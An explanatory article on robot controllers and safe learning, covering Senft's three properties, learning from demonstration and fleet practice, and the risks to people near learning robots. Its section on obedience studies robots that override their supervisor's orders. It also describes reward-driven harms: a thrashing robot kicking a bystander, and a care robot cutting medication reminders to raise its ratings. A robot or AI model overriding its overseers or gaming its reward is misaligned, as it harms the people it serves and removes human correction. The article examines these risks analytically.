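# Appropriateness, adaptivity and autonomy in robot controllers, and how a robot can stay safe while it learns

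## What do appropriateness, adaptivity and autonomy mean for a robot?

Social robots talk, listen and gesture, and they help people mainly through these interactions. Researchers have tried them as tutors, therapy aids and colleagues. Like any robot, a social robot runs a controller, the software that turns sensor readings into actions. Controllers for robots that work among people are hard to write because people differ and often do things that programmers didn't expect.

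*Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (Senft, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of Plymouth, judges a robot's controller by three properties. Appropriateness is how far the controller ensures that every action is safe for people, socially fitting and useful for the task. Adaptivity is the ability to handle new situations, adjust to particular people and improve with experience. Autonomy is how little human input the robot needs to act. A robot that works among people should have all three, but each kind of controller Senft compared lacked at least one.

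### How a controller chooses an action

A robot tutor is a good running example. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues placed one in schools, across a large touchscreen from children aged 8 to 10. Each child played a game about food webs, trying to keep ten animals alive for as long as possible by feeding them plants or other animals. The robot could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat a rule, draw attention to an animal, or slide an animal towards something it eats as a hint.

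At each moment the controller holds a description of the situation, called the state. In this game the state was a list of 210 numbers, including the distances between animals and the time since recent events. An action is one thing the robot can do, and the tutor had 655 of them, counting each movement, gesture and remark separately. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, written as a function π(s) = a, where s is the state and a is the action. Some policies instead assign probabilities to actions, written π(a | s), so the robot may act differently when it returns to the same state.

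Nobody can write out such a policy case by case, because even if each of the 210 numbers could take only two values, there would be more than 10^63 possible states. Programmers therefore either write general rules or have the robot learn a policy. There are two classic methods for learning one.

In learning from demonstration, a person shows the robot what to do. The demonstrations are recorded as pairs of a state and the action the person chose in that state. An algorithm then looks for a policy that picks similar actions in similar states. If the teacher usually had the robot congratulate a child just after a correct feeding, the learned policy should do the same with the next child.

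In reinforcement learning, the robot tries an action, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its policy to maximise the expected total of future rewards. This total is usually written as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A robot tutor might earn a point whenever the child discovers a new correct feeding. Such a reward would leave out whether the child felt hurried or patronised, unless someone found a way to score that too. The robot learns the value of an unfamiliar action by trying it, which is called exploration. Exploration does little harm in a simulator, but Senft and colleagues point out that simulators reproduce human behaviour badly, so a social robot would have to explore on real people, with the risks that brings.

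### The supervisor, the robot and the partner

In the food-web study, an adult with a tablet guided the robot while a child played. Senft and colleagues describe this as a change from a pair, teacher and child, to a trio of teacher, robot and child. The robot in this trio has separate relationships with a supervisor and a partner. The supervisor, here the adult, oversees the robot and can command or correct it. The partner, here the child, is the person the robot serves or works beside, and is affected by what it does.

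The distinction matters because a controller can work well for only one of the two people, the child or the supervisor. A robot that never needs its supervisor's help may still give the child bad advice. A robot may also treat the child well only because its supervisor is choosing every word, which is exhausting.

Researchers do not always distinguish a robot's supervisor from its interaction partner in the same way. In *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, Maure and Bruno (2025) reviewed 70 studies of robots that assist people through social interaction. They counted the robot as a participant in each interaction but left out any adult operating it from the side. They also note that in some applications the operator is the person the robot is there to help, so the supervisor and partner are the same person. In a hospital, several people may share the supervisor's role. *Toward Autonomous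 Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends stating separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable.

### Appropriateness

Appropriateness, Senft's first property, covers the task, the timing, the social fit and the safety of an action. A hint that wrongly says an animal eats grass fails on the task. A correct hint fails on timing if the child was about to work out the answer alone. Congratulating a child whose animals have all just died is socially wrong, though the same words would have been welcome a minute earlier. On safety, an arm that swings into a child's space can cause physical harm, and a remark can cause distress. Whether an action is appropriate therefore depends on the state in which the robot takes it, so a list of permitted actions could not ensure appropriateness by itself.

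The teacher's behaviour in the food-web study suggests that timing is an important part of acting appropriately. Senft and colleagues measured how long after a feeding each type of action came. The types differed clearly, except that encouragement and reminders of the rules came at similar times. A policy that copied the right mix of remarks but timed them at random would have missed much of what the teacher was doing.

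The definition applies to every action, so choosing well on average is not enough. The supervised robot in that study carried out roughly fifty actions with each child, so a controller that chose well 98% of the time would still make about one mistake per child. Whether that is tolerable depends on the mistake. Senft and colleagues require the robot's behaviour to be acceptable at all times, from the first moment of learning, by which they mean socially and physically safe, even if not perfectly appropriate. A dull tutor can meet that standard, but one that frightens children fails it even if it later improves.

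### Adaptivity

The second property has three parts, and a robot can have one without the others.

Generalisation is the ability to act sensibly in situations that the designers did not foresee or the demonstrations did not include. Personalisation means adjusting to the particular partner, since one child may want constant encouragement that another finds irritating. Learning means using experience to get better over time or to pick up new skills.

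A robot tutor that asks for a child's age and then selects one of three difficulty levels personalises in a crude way, but it does not improve with experience. A policy trained on demonstrations and then frozen may cope with states that no demonstrator met, but it no longer improves either. Descriptions of a robot as "adaptive" often do not specify whether it can personalise, handle new states or improve with experience.

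### Autonomy

For Senft, autonomy ranges from full human control to no human involvement. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, define it more fully as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan from what it senses and act on the plan, in pursuit of some goal, with little or no external control. The goal may come from a person. A later wording, which Maure and Bruno quote, is stricter and requires the robot to do this "without external control".

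Both definitions treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Beer and colleagues divide the range into ten levels according to who senses, who plans and who acts:

- At the lowest level, manual teleoperation, a person does all three through the robot.
- In assisted teleoperation, two levels up, the person still drives, but the robot steers away from obstacles.
- Around the middle, in what they call decision support, person and robot both generate plans, the person chooses one and the robot carries it out.
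- Under supervisory control, the eighth level, the robot does everything while a person watches continuously and can override it.
- At the tenth level no person intervenes at all.

They describe the borders between levels as blurred. An older scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, includes a step in which the computer gives a person a limited time to veto its choice, then acts. This step is particularly relevant to robots that learn under supervision.

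A robot's level of autonomy also depends on how broadly one defines the task. Beer and colleagues give the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It vacuums a flat floor by itself, but it is only partly autonomous if the job includes picking objects off the floor and emptying the dust bin. It cannot do the job at all on stairs.

One common way to measure a robot's autonomy is by the share of time it works without help. If a person controls it for 25% of the time, its autonomy is 75%. Beer and colleagues warn that other things can affect this figure, including misplaced trust. A supervisor who trusts the robot too much will seldom step in, so the robot will score as highly autonomous regardless of how well it works alone. The measure does capture the practical appeal of autonomy. The interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* gives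 the example of a delivery robot, which people can instruct at intervals and otherwise ignore, whereas a teleoperated robot occupies someone for the whole task.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, object to measuring autonomy on a single scale of human involvement. Of the 500 papers they reviewed, 238 used the word only as a label, with no definition stated or implied. They distinguish operational autonomy, which means running without a human operator, from the robot's own goal-directed activity. A robot that wanders aimlessly has much operational autonomy but little goal-directed activity, while a drone swarm under close human control has the reverse. Senft's notion of autonomy is close to operational autonomy, so it doesn't count the work people did before the robot was switched on, and a robot that merely replays a recording can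 score very well.

### Five kinds of controller

Senft used the three properties to compare five kinds of controller found in research on human-robot interaction. The ratings are qualitative judgements made in 2018, and the table describes them in words.

| Controller | Appropriateness | Adaptivity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Good while events follow the script | Almost none | High |
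| Preprogrammed adaptation | Good within the variations foreseen | Limited to those variations | High |
| Human remote control (Wizard of Oz) | High, if the operator is skilled | High, through the operator | Almost none |
| Learning from demonstration | Depends on the demonstrations | Some generalisation; learning usually stops after training | High once trained |
| Planning | Good where the robot's model is accurate | Handles new situations that the model covers | High |

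A fixed script runs the same steps in the same order. Designers still use scripts because they can check every line beforehand. In the kindergarten study *Yeah, I Can Play That* (2026), researchers in Lübeck considered running the humanoid robot Pepper on a large language model, then chose a fixed procedure for their first sessions with children. After each question, the robot's tablet showed a "yes" and a "no" button. The buttons kept the children's answers within what the script could handle, but the children could not tell the robot anything else.

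Preprogrammed adaptation is more flexible than a fixed script. The programmer picks a few quantities to track, such as the number of wrong answers, and writes rules that change the robot's behaviour when those quantities change. This partly personalises the behaviour, but the programmer must foresee every difference that will matter, and the rules don't change until someone rewrites them.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person operates the robot while the partner believes, or half believes, that it acts by itself. The operator's judgement makes the robot's behaviour appropriate and adaptive, but this needs that person's full attention. According to Maure and Bruno, researchers also complain that such studies really observe two humans interacting through a machine, and that the method deceives the partner and makes the operator take part in the deception.

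Learning from demonstration is meant to preserve human judgement in a robot's behaviour without requiring a person to keep controlling it. Senft and colleagues describe its limitations in social settings. Researchers typically collect data from people interacting with each other or from Wizard of Oz sessions, then compute a policy from it once. Updating that policy with new examples takes considerable technical work, so a schoolteacher who dislikes something the robot does cannot easily correct it. Supervision also usually ends when training does, so nobody is there to stop the robot from making a poor choice in a state that the demonstrations did not cover.

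A planning controller uses a model of how each action changes the world to search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Unlike a script, it can handle situations that no programmer spelled out. The model is its weak point around people, because predicting how a nine-year-old will react to a third reminder of the rules is much harder than predicting where a block will be after the robot pushes it. A plan based on a wrong prediction may be inappropriate from the first step.

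The five do not include reinforcement learning. Senft and colleagues judged its classic form poorly suited to direct use with people because it learns slowly and by making errors. In Senft's proposal, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), an operator starts by controlling the robot remotely. The robot learns from the operator and proposes actions, which the operator can cancel.

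### Controllers built on language models

Robots that run on large language models came after this comparison and do not fit neatly into any of its rows. For *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a storytelling robot for children aged 4 to 6 and left it in the homes of ten children for eight days. Parents chose the words to teach. The robot then used a language model to write stories that used those words and drew on each child's interests, and it talked with the child about them. Antony and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on robots for children's learning, much of which relied on scripts or Wizard of Oz control.

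By Senft's criteria, such a robot is highly autonomous, since the parents set goals but do not choose its sentences. It also personalises and generalises far beyond what preprogrammed rules allow. These abilities do not show that it learns, because a language model can adjust to a conversation without any lasting change in its policy.

Appropriateness is the harder question, because nobody can read the robot's lines in advance. *Teachy Mini* (2026), a study of a language-model tutor for university students, lists misinformation and the reinforcement of students' wrong answers among the risks. The tutor's developers tried to limit these risks by giving the model written instructions and tying its explanations to the course slides. The 24 participants rated this robot as significantly closer to responsible tutoring than a control robot. Their ratings are encouraging about its general conduct,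 but a favourable rating of a whole session does not show that every explanation in it was correct.

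## When does improving one property improve the others, and when does it make them worse?

Adaptivity looks like the property to work on first, because a robot that learns should come to act more appropriately and need less help. Senft agreed, but warned that learning can raise appropriateness and autonomy only after a period in which the policy is still poor and the partner has to put up with the robot. Senft concluded that some mechanism must keep behaviour appropriate at every stage of learning.

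A learning robot can't easily avoid a period of poor performance, because it has to explore. If the robot tutor has always waited ten seconds before giving a hint, it has to try five seconds to find out whether a particular child would do better with that, and some children will find the earlier hint an interruption.

Demonstrations shorten the period when a learning robot performs poorly, because it starts by copying a competent person, but they do not remove it. *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's announcement of a model that learns on the job, reports that a robot trained only on demonstrations still makes small mistakes, such as placing its gripper slightly wrong. Such a mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, so the errors compound. The company found that it is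 not hard to reach a 50% success rate this way, but very hard to get the robot to succeed every time.

An intervention can stop an error before it does damage, and it also gives the robot an example of what to do in a situation that the demonstrations lacked. In this case, the intervention that protects the partner also improves the policy.

### Fewer errors, less attention

As the policy improves, the supervisor should have less to correct. Physical Intelligence gives an example from Weave, a company that uses its models to handle laundry. Adding Weave's data to the model's initial training halved the number of interventions per load. The robot also had 42% fewer episodes of missing its grasp twice or more in a row, so interventions did not fall only because people were watching less closely.

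A supervisor who sees fewer errors has good reason to step back. The danger is that the supervisor's attention may fall faster than the robot's error rate. Imagine a robot that proposes 100 actions an hour to a supervisor, who tries to cancel the wrong ones:

| | Early in learning | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals | 60% | 95% |
| Wrong proposals per hour | 40 | 5 |
| Share of wrong proposals the supervisor misses | 2% | 20% |
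| Wrong actions cancelled per hour | 39.2 | 4 |
| Wrong actions that reach the partner per hour | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The policy now makes an eighth as many mistakes, yet the partner experiences 25% more of them. The supervisor would probably not notice the increase, because they now cancel an action every 15 minutes instead of every minute and a half. The robot's autonomy, measured as the share of actions that need no intervention, has risen from about 61% to 96%. Anyone who tracked only the policy's accuracy and the supervisor's workload would report a success.

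In general, the number of wrong actions that reach the partner each hour is N(1 − p)m, where N is the number of proposals per hour, p is the share that are correct and m is the share of errors the supervisor misses. In the example, learning helps the partner only if m stays below 16%. The miss rates are invented, but research on lapses of attention gives reason to expect that m will rise as errors become rare. Even a fully attentive supervisor could miss a larger share of errors if the robot has learned to avoid obvious mistakes but still makes subtle ones.

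This calculation counts all errors equally, although some are worse than others. If the later errors are mostly dull remarks and the earlier ones were frightening, the partner is better off with 1.0 errors an hour than with 0.8. The supervisor is also still useful. Without it, the later policy would take five wrong actions an hour instead of one, and a policy working alone would have to be 99.2% correct to match the original 0.8.

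### What a robot gains by disobeying

The example assumes that the supervisor is right whenever they notice something, but supervisors also make mistakes. A tired teacher may have the robot repeat a rule that the child already knows. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what a robot loses by following every order.

In this model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same result, but only the person knows what is valuable. The value of action a in state s is θᵀφ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the action, and θ is the weight the person puts on each feature. The robot must infer θ from the orders. The person usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of an order is proportional to exp(value/β), where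 value is the value of the ordered action, so a larger β means a less reliable person.

Milli and colleagues then define two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the expected value of the robot's action minus the expected value of the action the person ordered. If the robot follows every order, the two actions are always the same and Δ is zero, so a robot can gain from autonomy only if it sometimes disobeys.

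This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and Milli and colleagues call it a remark. Their theorems concern a robot that starts with a probability for each possible θ, updates those probabilities after every order, and chooses the action that is best for the resulting average of θ. In expectation, this robot never does worse than an obedient one, and it matches the obedient robot throughout only if the person always gives the best order. In the long run, it reaches the largest possible advantage over the obedient robot and follows orders only when they are optimal. Its eventual advantage is larger with an unreliable person than with a reliable one, but it learns more slowly because unreliable orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

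The proofs rest on strong assumptions, including that the robot's action at one step doesn't affect the situation at the next. Under that assumption, the robot can do no lasting damage and has no reason to explore. A robot tutor doesn't meet this condition, because a child upset by a remark is still upset a minute later. The advantage Δ is also an average, so a robot could have a high Δ while occasionally doing something terrible. Such a robot would fail Senft's standard, which applies to every action.

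The robot's model of what people care about must also be right. Suppose a robot tutor's model includes correct feedings and the pace of the game, but not distress. The supervisor sees that the child is close to tears and orders the robot to keep quiet. The robot can interpret the order only as a mistake or as a sign that the supervisor doesn't much value correct feedings. If it decides the order was a mistake, it gives the hint despite the order.

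Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error with ten possible actions at each step and randomly drawn preferences. Their robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the θ that made the person's orders most probable. When the robot's model lacked features that the person cared about, it disobeyed more than it should have, and its advantage over obeying could become negative. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the true model, but it still ended with the full advantage. So a designer who is unsure what matters to people should include too many features rather than too few.

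A wrong guess about the person's reliability had no effect on the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, although it can change those of the theoretically optimal robot. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should also nearly always agree with an order if it has received no others. Milli and colleagues used this to test the robot's model. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one had it been the first. If it disagreed too often, its model was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when the model was missing features, and as well when it was not. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

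A supervisor who can only cancel actions has less control than one who chooses every action. The robot can propose something the supervisor would never have thought of, and the supervisor may allow it. A very cautious supervisor removes this benefit by cancelling everything unfamiliar. The robot then has data only on familiar actions and cannot discover better ones.

People may also stop trusting a robot that disobeys them, which the model leaves out. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, measured this with 51 people, who used a joystick to direct a robot arm clearing two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle the arm should take first. The researchers then made the other bottle the better choice, worth 11 points to the robot instead of 10. One group's robot always went for the better bottle, whatever they did with the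 joystick. Another group's robot went along with their choice. The third group's robot steered towards the better bottle while estimating how willing the person was to change their mind, and gave way if they insisted.

The robot that ignored people inevitably scored highest, but they trusted it significantly less than the one that sometimes gave way. Of the 16 people who worked with the robot that could give way, 9 had switched to the better bottle by the last of three trials. With the compliant robot, 15 of 17 stuck to the worse bottle throughout. Nikolaidis and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between these two groups, though groups this small could hide a moderate one. The experiment was also designed so that the robot's choice was better than the person's, which is often not the case while a robot is still learning.

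### Robots that learn at work

Autonomy can also help adaptivity, because a robot that works alone gathers experience without taking up an expert's time. Someone who drives a robot by remote control produces at most one hour of data per hour of work. If robots can learn from unassisted runs, one person can oversee several of them and collect much more.

Early systems relied mainly on the data that came from people. In Sirius, which Huihan Liu and colleagues described in 2022, a person watched a robot arm and took over when it was about to fail. The robot then retrained with extra weight on those corrections.

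Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, made much more use of the robot's own attempts, including bad ones. Their method, RECAP, trains a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It starts from demonstrations and then repeats three steps:

1. Robots attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
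2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action shortens the predicted time by enough, it counts as a good one.
3. The policy retrains on all the data, with a label on every action saying whether it was good. At work the robot always receives the "good" label as part of its input, so it produces the kind of action that went with that label in training.

The amount of human help varied by task. To learn to fold T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successful folds per hour rose by 50% over both rounds. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with expert interventions. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second.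 The success rate improved both times, so the first round made the robot more reliable but slower, and the second made it both more reliable and faster.

On the harder tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled hourly output and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight. They also used RECAP to remove one fault, folding a shirt with its collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time from a starting position from which the earlier policy had often failed.

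The uncorrected attempts mattered because corrections have limits. Amin and colleagues note that experts' corrections vary in quality and cannot easily improve subtle things such as overall speed. Yet RECAP labels every human correction as good, so the robot learns to imitate the clumsy ones too. Milli and colleagues warned about this assumption that the supervisor is reliable.

RECAP kept the period of poor performance mild by exploring very little. The robot mostly did what its policy already favoured, and variety came from randomness in the policy and from human interventions. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable when the starting policy is already decent, but the robot is unlikely to discover a very different way of doing the task. They also retrained in batches, for convenience, so the policy did not change while a robot was working. This makes it possible to test each new version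 between batches, before the robot uses it.

A successor, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), spread the learning over 16 two-armed robots that shared a single policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. The policy learned from both the robots' autonomous work and occasional human interventions. It reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. The largest gains came on the long tasks, which take three to five minutes and give small errors more time to compound.

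*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) went further and dropped expert corrections once the robots had a competent starting policy. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of its record from just before the end of the run and searched other robots' successful runs for similar moments. It then trained more heavily on what those robots had done next. Failures therefore determined what the policy practised, but the policy did not copy the failed actions.

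With 96 robots learning to package phones, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, and failures per 120 attempts fell from 25 to 2. Across five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%, and larger fleets generally did better. People still had to reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or failure, so human work continued to grow with the fleet, though most of it no longer required an expert.

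These results are the strongest evidence so far that the properties can improve one another. Autonomy produced experience, which improved the policy, and the better policy needed less correction. The results also bring the supervisor closer to the situation in the 100-actions example. Failures in phone packaging became about twelve times rarer. If a supervisor had missed 2% of them at the start, the miss rate would have to exceed 25% for more failures to get through than originally did.

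Giving the robot more ability before it starts working with its partner also shortens the period when it performs poorly. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that matches specially trained models on a wide range of dexterous tasks and can perform some tasks that were absent from its training data. A robot that starts at that level has less to learn by trial and error in front of its partner.

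All of these robots handled objects, and the three methods that learned from practice scored attempts mainly by whether the task succeeded. RECAP also rewarded speed by subtracting a point for every time step. Swinging an arm quickly past someone's face would lower the score only if a rater marked the attempt as a failure because of it. A robot could become much better at packaging phones without becoming any safer for people nearby.

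## Why can a robot that is still learning harm people nearby?

A robot's mistakes can cause other harms besides physical injury. Senft and colleagues list distress, annoyance and poorer learning among the risks of wrong behaviour in their tutoring study. Failing to act can also cause harm, as when a care robot does not remind a patient to take a medicine. People may also lose trust in a robot that makes mistakes and ignore it later when it is right.

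These harms need different protection. Stopping a robot arm will often prevent an injury, but stopping a medication robot means the patient misses a dose. Designers therefore can't assume that doing nothing is always safe.

### Random exploration

The simplest way to explore is to take the action that looks best most of the time and otherwise pick one at random. This is risky for a robot with as many actions as Senft's tutor, which had 655. The calculation below shows how risky, using four assumptions that do not come from the study:

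- At any moment, 20 of the 655 actions suit the situation.
- The robot acts four times a minute.
- It picks 10% of its actions at random, with every action equally likely.
- All its other actions are right.

A random pick is then wrong with probability 635/655, or 97%. In an hour the robot takes 240 actions, 24 of them at random. About 23 of those are wrong, even though its overall accuracy is still 90%. The supervised sessions in the real study took a little over three hours in total for 25 children, so at this rate each child would have experienced about three wrong actions.

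Even if 100 actions suited the moment instead of 20, the robot would still take about 20 wrong ones an hour. The rate of exploration matters far more. Cutting it from 10% to 1% would reduce the wrong actions to about two an hour, but the robot would then need at least 273 hours of random picks, instead of 27, to try every action once. Even then, it would have seen how each action worked in only one state.

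Many of these mistakes, such as sliding an animal to a pointless spot on the screen, would be harmless. But a robot choosing at random is as likely to pick the worst available action as any other, and if the robot is strong, that action may injure someone.

### Confident mistakes

Even with exploration switched off, a robot with little data can harm people because it can be wrong about which action is best. Suppose a robot tutor has tried 100 different hints once each, and each hint helps 30% of the time. About 30 of them will have a perfect record by luck. If the robot ranks hints only by past success, it will prefer all of these to a hint that has worked 40 times out of 50. It will give children about 30 unhelpful hints before it settles on the reliable one.

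A policy also produces an action for every state, including states unlike any in its training. In July 2025 a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot weighing 47 kg, thrashed while hanging from a crane and brought the crane down, narrowly missing the people nearby. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reports that Cix Liv, whose company was testing the robot, attributed the thrashing to running a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If the policy had learned to balance by pushing against a floor, its corrections would not have steadied the robot in mid-air. Nobody has independently verified the video of the incident, and some people suspected a publicity stunt.

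A robot can also mistake an unfamiliar state for a familiar one. *KinetIQ Ascend*, the robot maker Humanoid's account of its training method, describes a problem called causal confusion. The person who demonstrates a task may act on things that the robot cannot sense or remember, so the robot learns to rely on something visible that usually accompanies those things. Suppose a teacher encourages children who look discouraged, but the robot cannot detect their expressions. If discouraged children usually stop playing for a while, the robot may learn to encourage any child who stops. It will interrupt children who are thinking. Some children in the tutoring study did wait on purpose, which Senft and colleagues had not expected.

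### How small imitation errors grow

The compounding of small imitation errors can get much worse as tasks get longer. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound on this effect that Ross and Bagnell had already proved:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps in the task, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of the robot's policy, and J(π*) is the teacher's. The error rate ε is the probability that the robot would choose a different action from the teacher in the states that the teacher visits. The cost can represent anything that fits the scale, including harm to the partner.

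*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The probability that the robot makes its first mistake at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the robot is lost from then on and pays the full cost at each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Adding this up over all values of t gives a total that grows roughly with T²ε until it approaches T, the most the robot can lose. With an error rate of 1%, the numbers are:

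| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps if every mistake stays isolated | Expected wrong steps if the robot never recovers | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

The tutor took about 50 actions per child. If a first mistake always put the robot in a situation it could not handle, a robot that matched the teacher 99% of the time could get more than a fifth of those actions wrong.

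That assumption is pessimistic. A child who receives one odd hint will usually keep playing, so the robot will soon be back in a familiar state. The quadratic growth is real for some tasks, though. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that Ross and Bagnell demonstrated it in a problem with only three states.

Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for tasks in which mistakes are easy to repair. The extra penalty is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to T, the length of the task. But if the damage is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the earlier one.

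This second bound requires a low error rate in the states that the robot itself reaches. To achieve this, Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, lets the robot act, records what the teacher would have done in each state, and retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. Collecting the data therefore requires letting a half-trained policy act. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games, where a crash does no harm. Around people, the robot would learn to recover from its mistakes by making them in front of its partner, unless the teacher intervened first.

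### Rewards that leave people out

Exploration and imitation errors should become less common as the robot learns, but more training may not reduce the harm caused by a reward that leaves out the partner's interests.

In a video that circulated in February 2026, a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, lost its balance in front of a crowd in China. It thrashed as it hit the ground and kicked a man in the nose, apparently the operator, who had tried to stop it from falling. In *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, Landymore quotes Eren Chen, who says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company. Chen blamed reinforcement learning that had trained the robot to do whatever it took to stand up. This is a competitor's opinion, not the result of an investigation, but Landymore notes that G1 robots in other videos often thrash when they fall.

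If Chen is right, the robot was doing what its reward favoured. Further training with the same reward would make it better at standing up, but would not teach it to avoid hitting someone's face.

Adding a penalty for hitting people helps only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a fallen robot gets upright two seconds sooner by thrashing, each second is worth one point, and thrashing hits a bystander in one fall out of 100. The penalty must then exceed 200 points for getting up more carefully to score higher. Such blows must also occur in training, presumably in a simulator, or the penalty will never affect the robot's policy.

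Rewards can also encourage a robot to do too little. If patients find medication reminders annoying and the reward comes from their ratings, a care robot can raise its score by reminding them less often.

### Changes that people do not expect

People can work safely with an imperfect robot if they know what it will do. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reviews several examples. Professional dancers came to trust an erratic robot as they learned to anticipate its habits. Logistics workers trusted an AI planning system more over time, even though it still made mistakes, because they had learned when to adjust its suggestions.

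When a robot learns, what people nearby know about its behaviour can become out of date. Suppose a hospital robot always stops at doorways, so nurses no longer look before stepping through. After being retrained overnight, it drives on whenever the gap is wide enough. The new policy may be faster and do no worse on the robot's own safety measures, but a nurse who relies on the old behaviour may walk into the robot. If the robot retrains in batches, its behaviour changes all at once.

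Behaviour can also change in ways nobody wanted. The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) shows a robot's arm drifting in a test after long reinforcement training.

### Why people are not like a simulator

A programmer can restart a simulator after any mistake, but Senft and colleagues point out that robots seldom recover fully from mistakes they make with people. An injury may be permanent, and a frightened child may refuse to play again.

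Practice with people is also slow. In the roughly three hours of supervised tutoring, the robot took about 1,250 actions, an average of fewer than two tries at each available action. A method that needs thousands of tries at each action would leave a robot clumsy for years.

People also have a right not to take part in an experiment. The parents of the children in the tutoring study gave informed consent, and two adults stayed in the room throughout. A visitor to a hospital where a robot is learning has usually not consented. Even a willing partner agrees based on how the robot behaves now, and it may behave differently next month.

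### What errors do to trust

Senft and colleagues argue that when people lose trust in a robot, the interaction breaks down and often cannot recover. Experiments in which robots made mild errors have mostly found less severe effects.

Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people each solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In every second puzzle the robot deliberately froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, but did not fall significantly further after the second or third. When the robot misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, people trusted it more if it admitted the problem, even if it could only say that something might have gone wrong. These conditions were favourable because the failures could not hurt anyone, participants knew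 the robot might make minor errors, and a faultless puzzle separated each failure from the next.

The experiment also tested whether people judge a robot less harshly when its failures are predictable. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, while the other 36 saw three different ones. After the second failure, those who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent than the others did. This difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust did not differ significantly at any point. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that predictability helps.

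Other studies show that an apology is not always enough to repair trust. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust before and after a robot failed at construction-style tasks and then apologised. The apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable, and after two errors they were less willing to give it work. An apology that includes a promise may even reduce trust. In an experiment that Tabatabaei and colleagues review, trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it did not respond to its failure. A learning robot runs this risk because it will probably fail again after telling people that it is getting better.

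People may lose trust in a robot even when its errors do not affect the result. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, average trust in a wearable robot that helps people grip objects rose from 69% to 86% when they first used it, then dropped significantly when it made errors. Yet the wearers recovered from most of the failed grasps and took no longer to finish the task. By contrast, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports that trust fell after a session without errors and rose after one with a failure, which surprised the researchers.

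People's behaviour toward a robot may also differ from what they say about it. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), people interacted with a home robot that behaved either correctly or faultily, and the robot then made some unusual requests. The faults changed people's opinion of the robot but did not substantially affect whether they complied. People did consider whether they could undo what the robot asked for.

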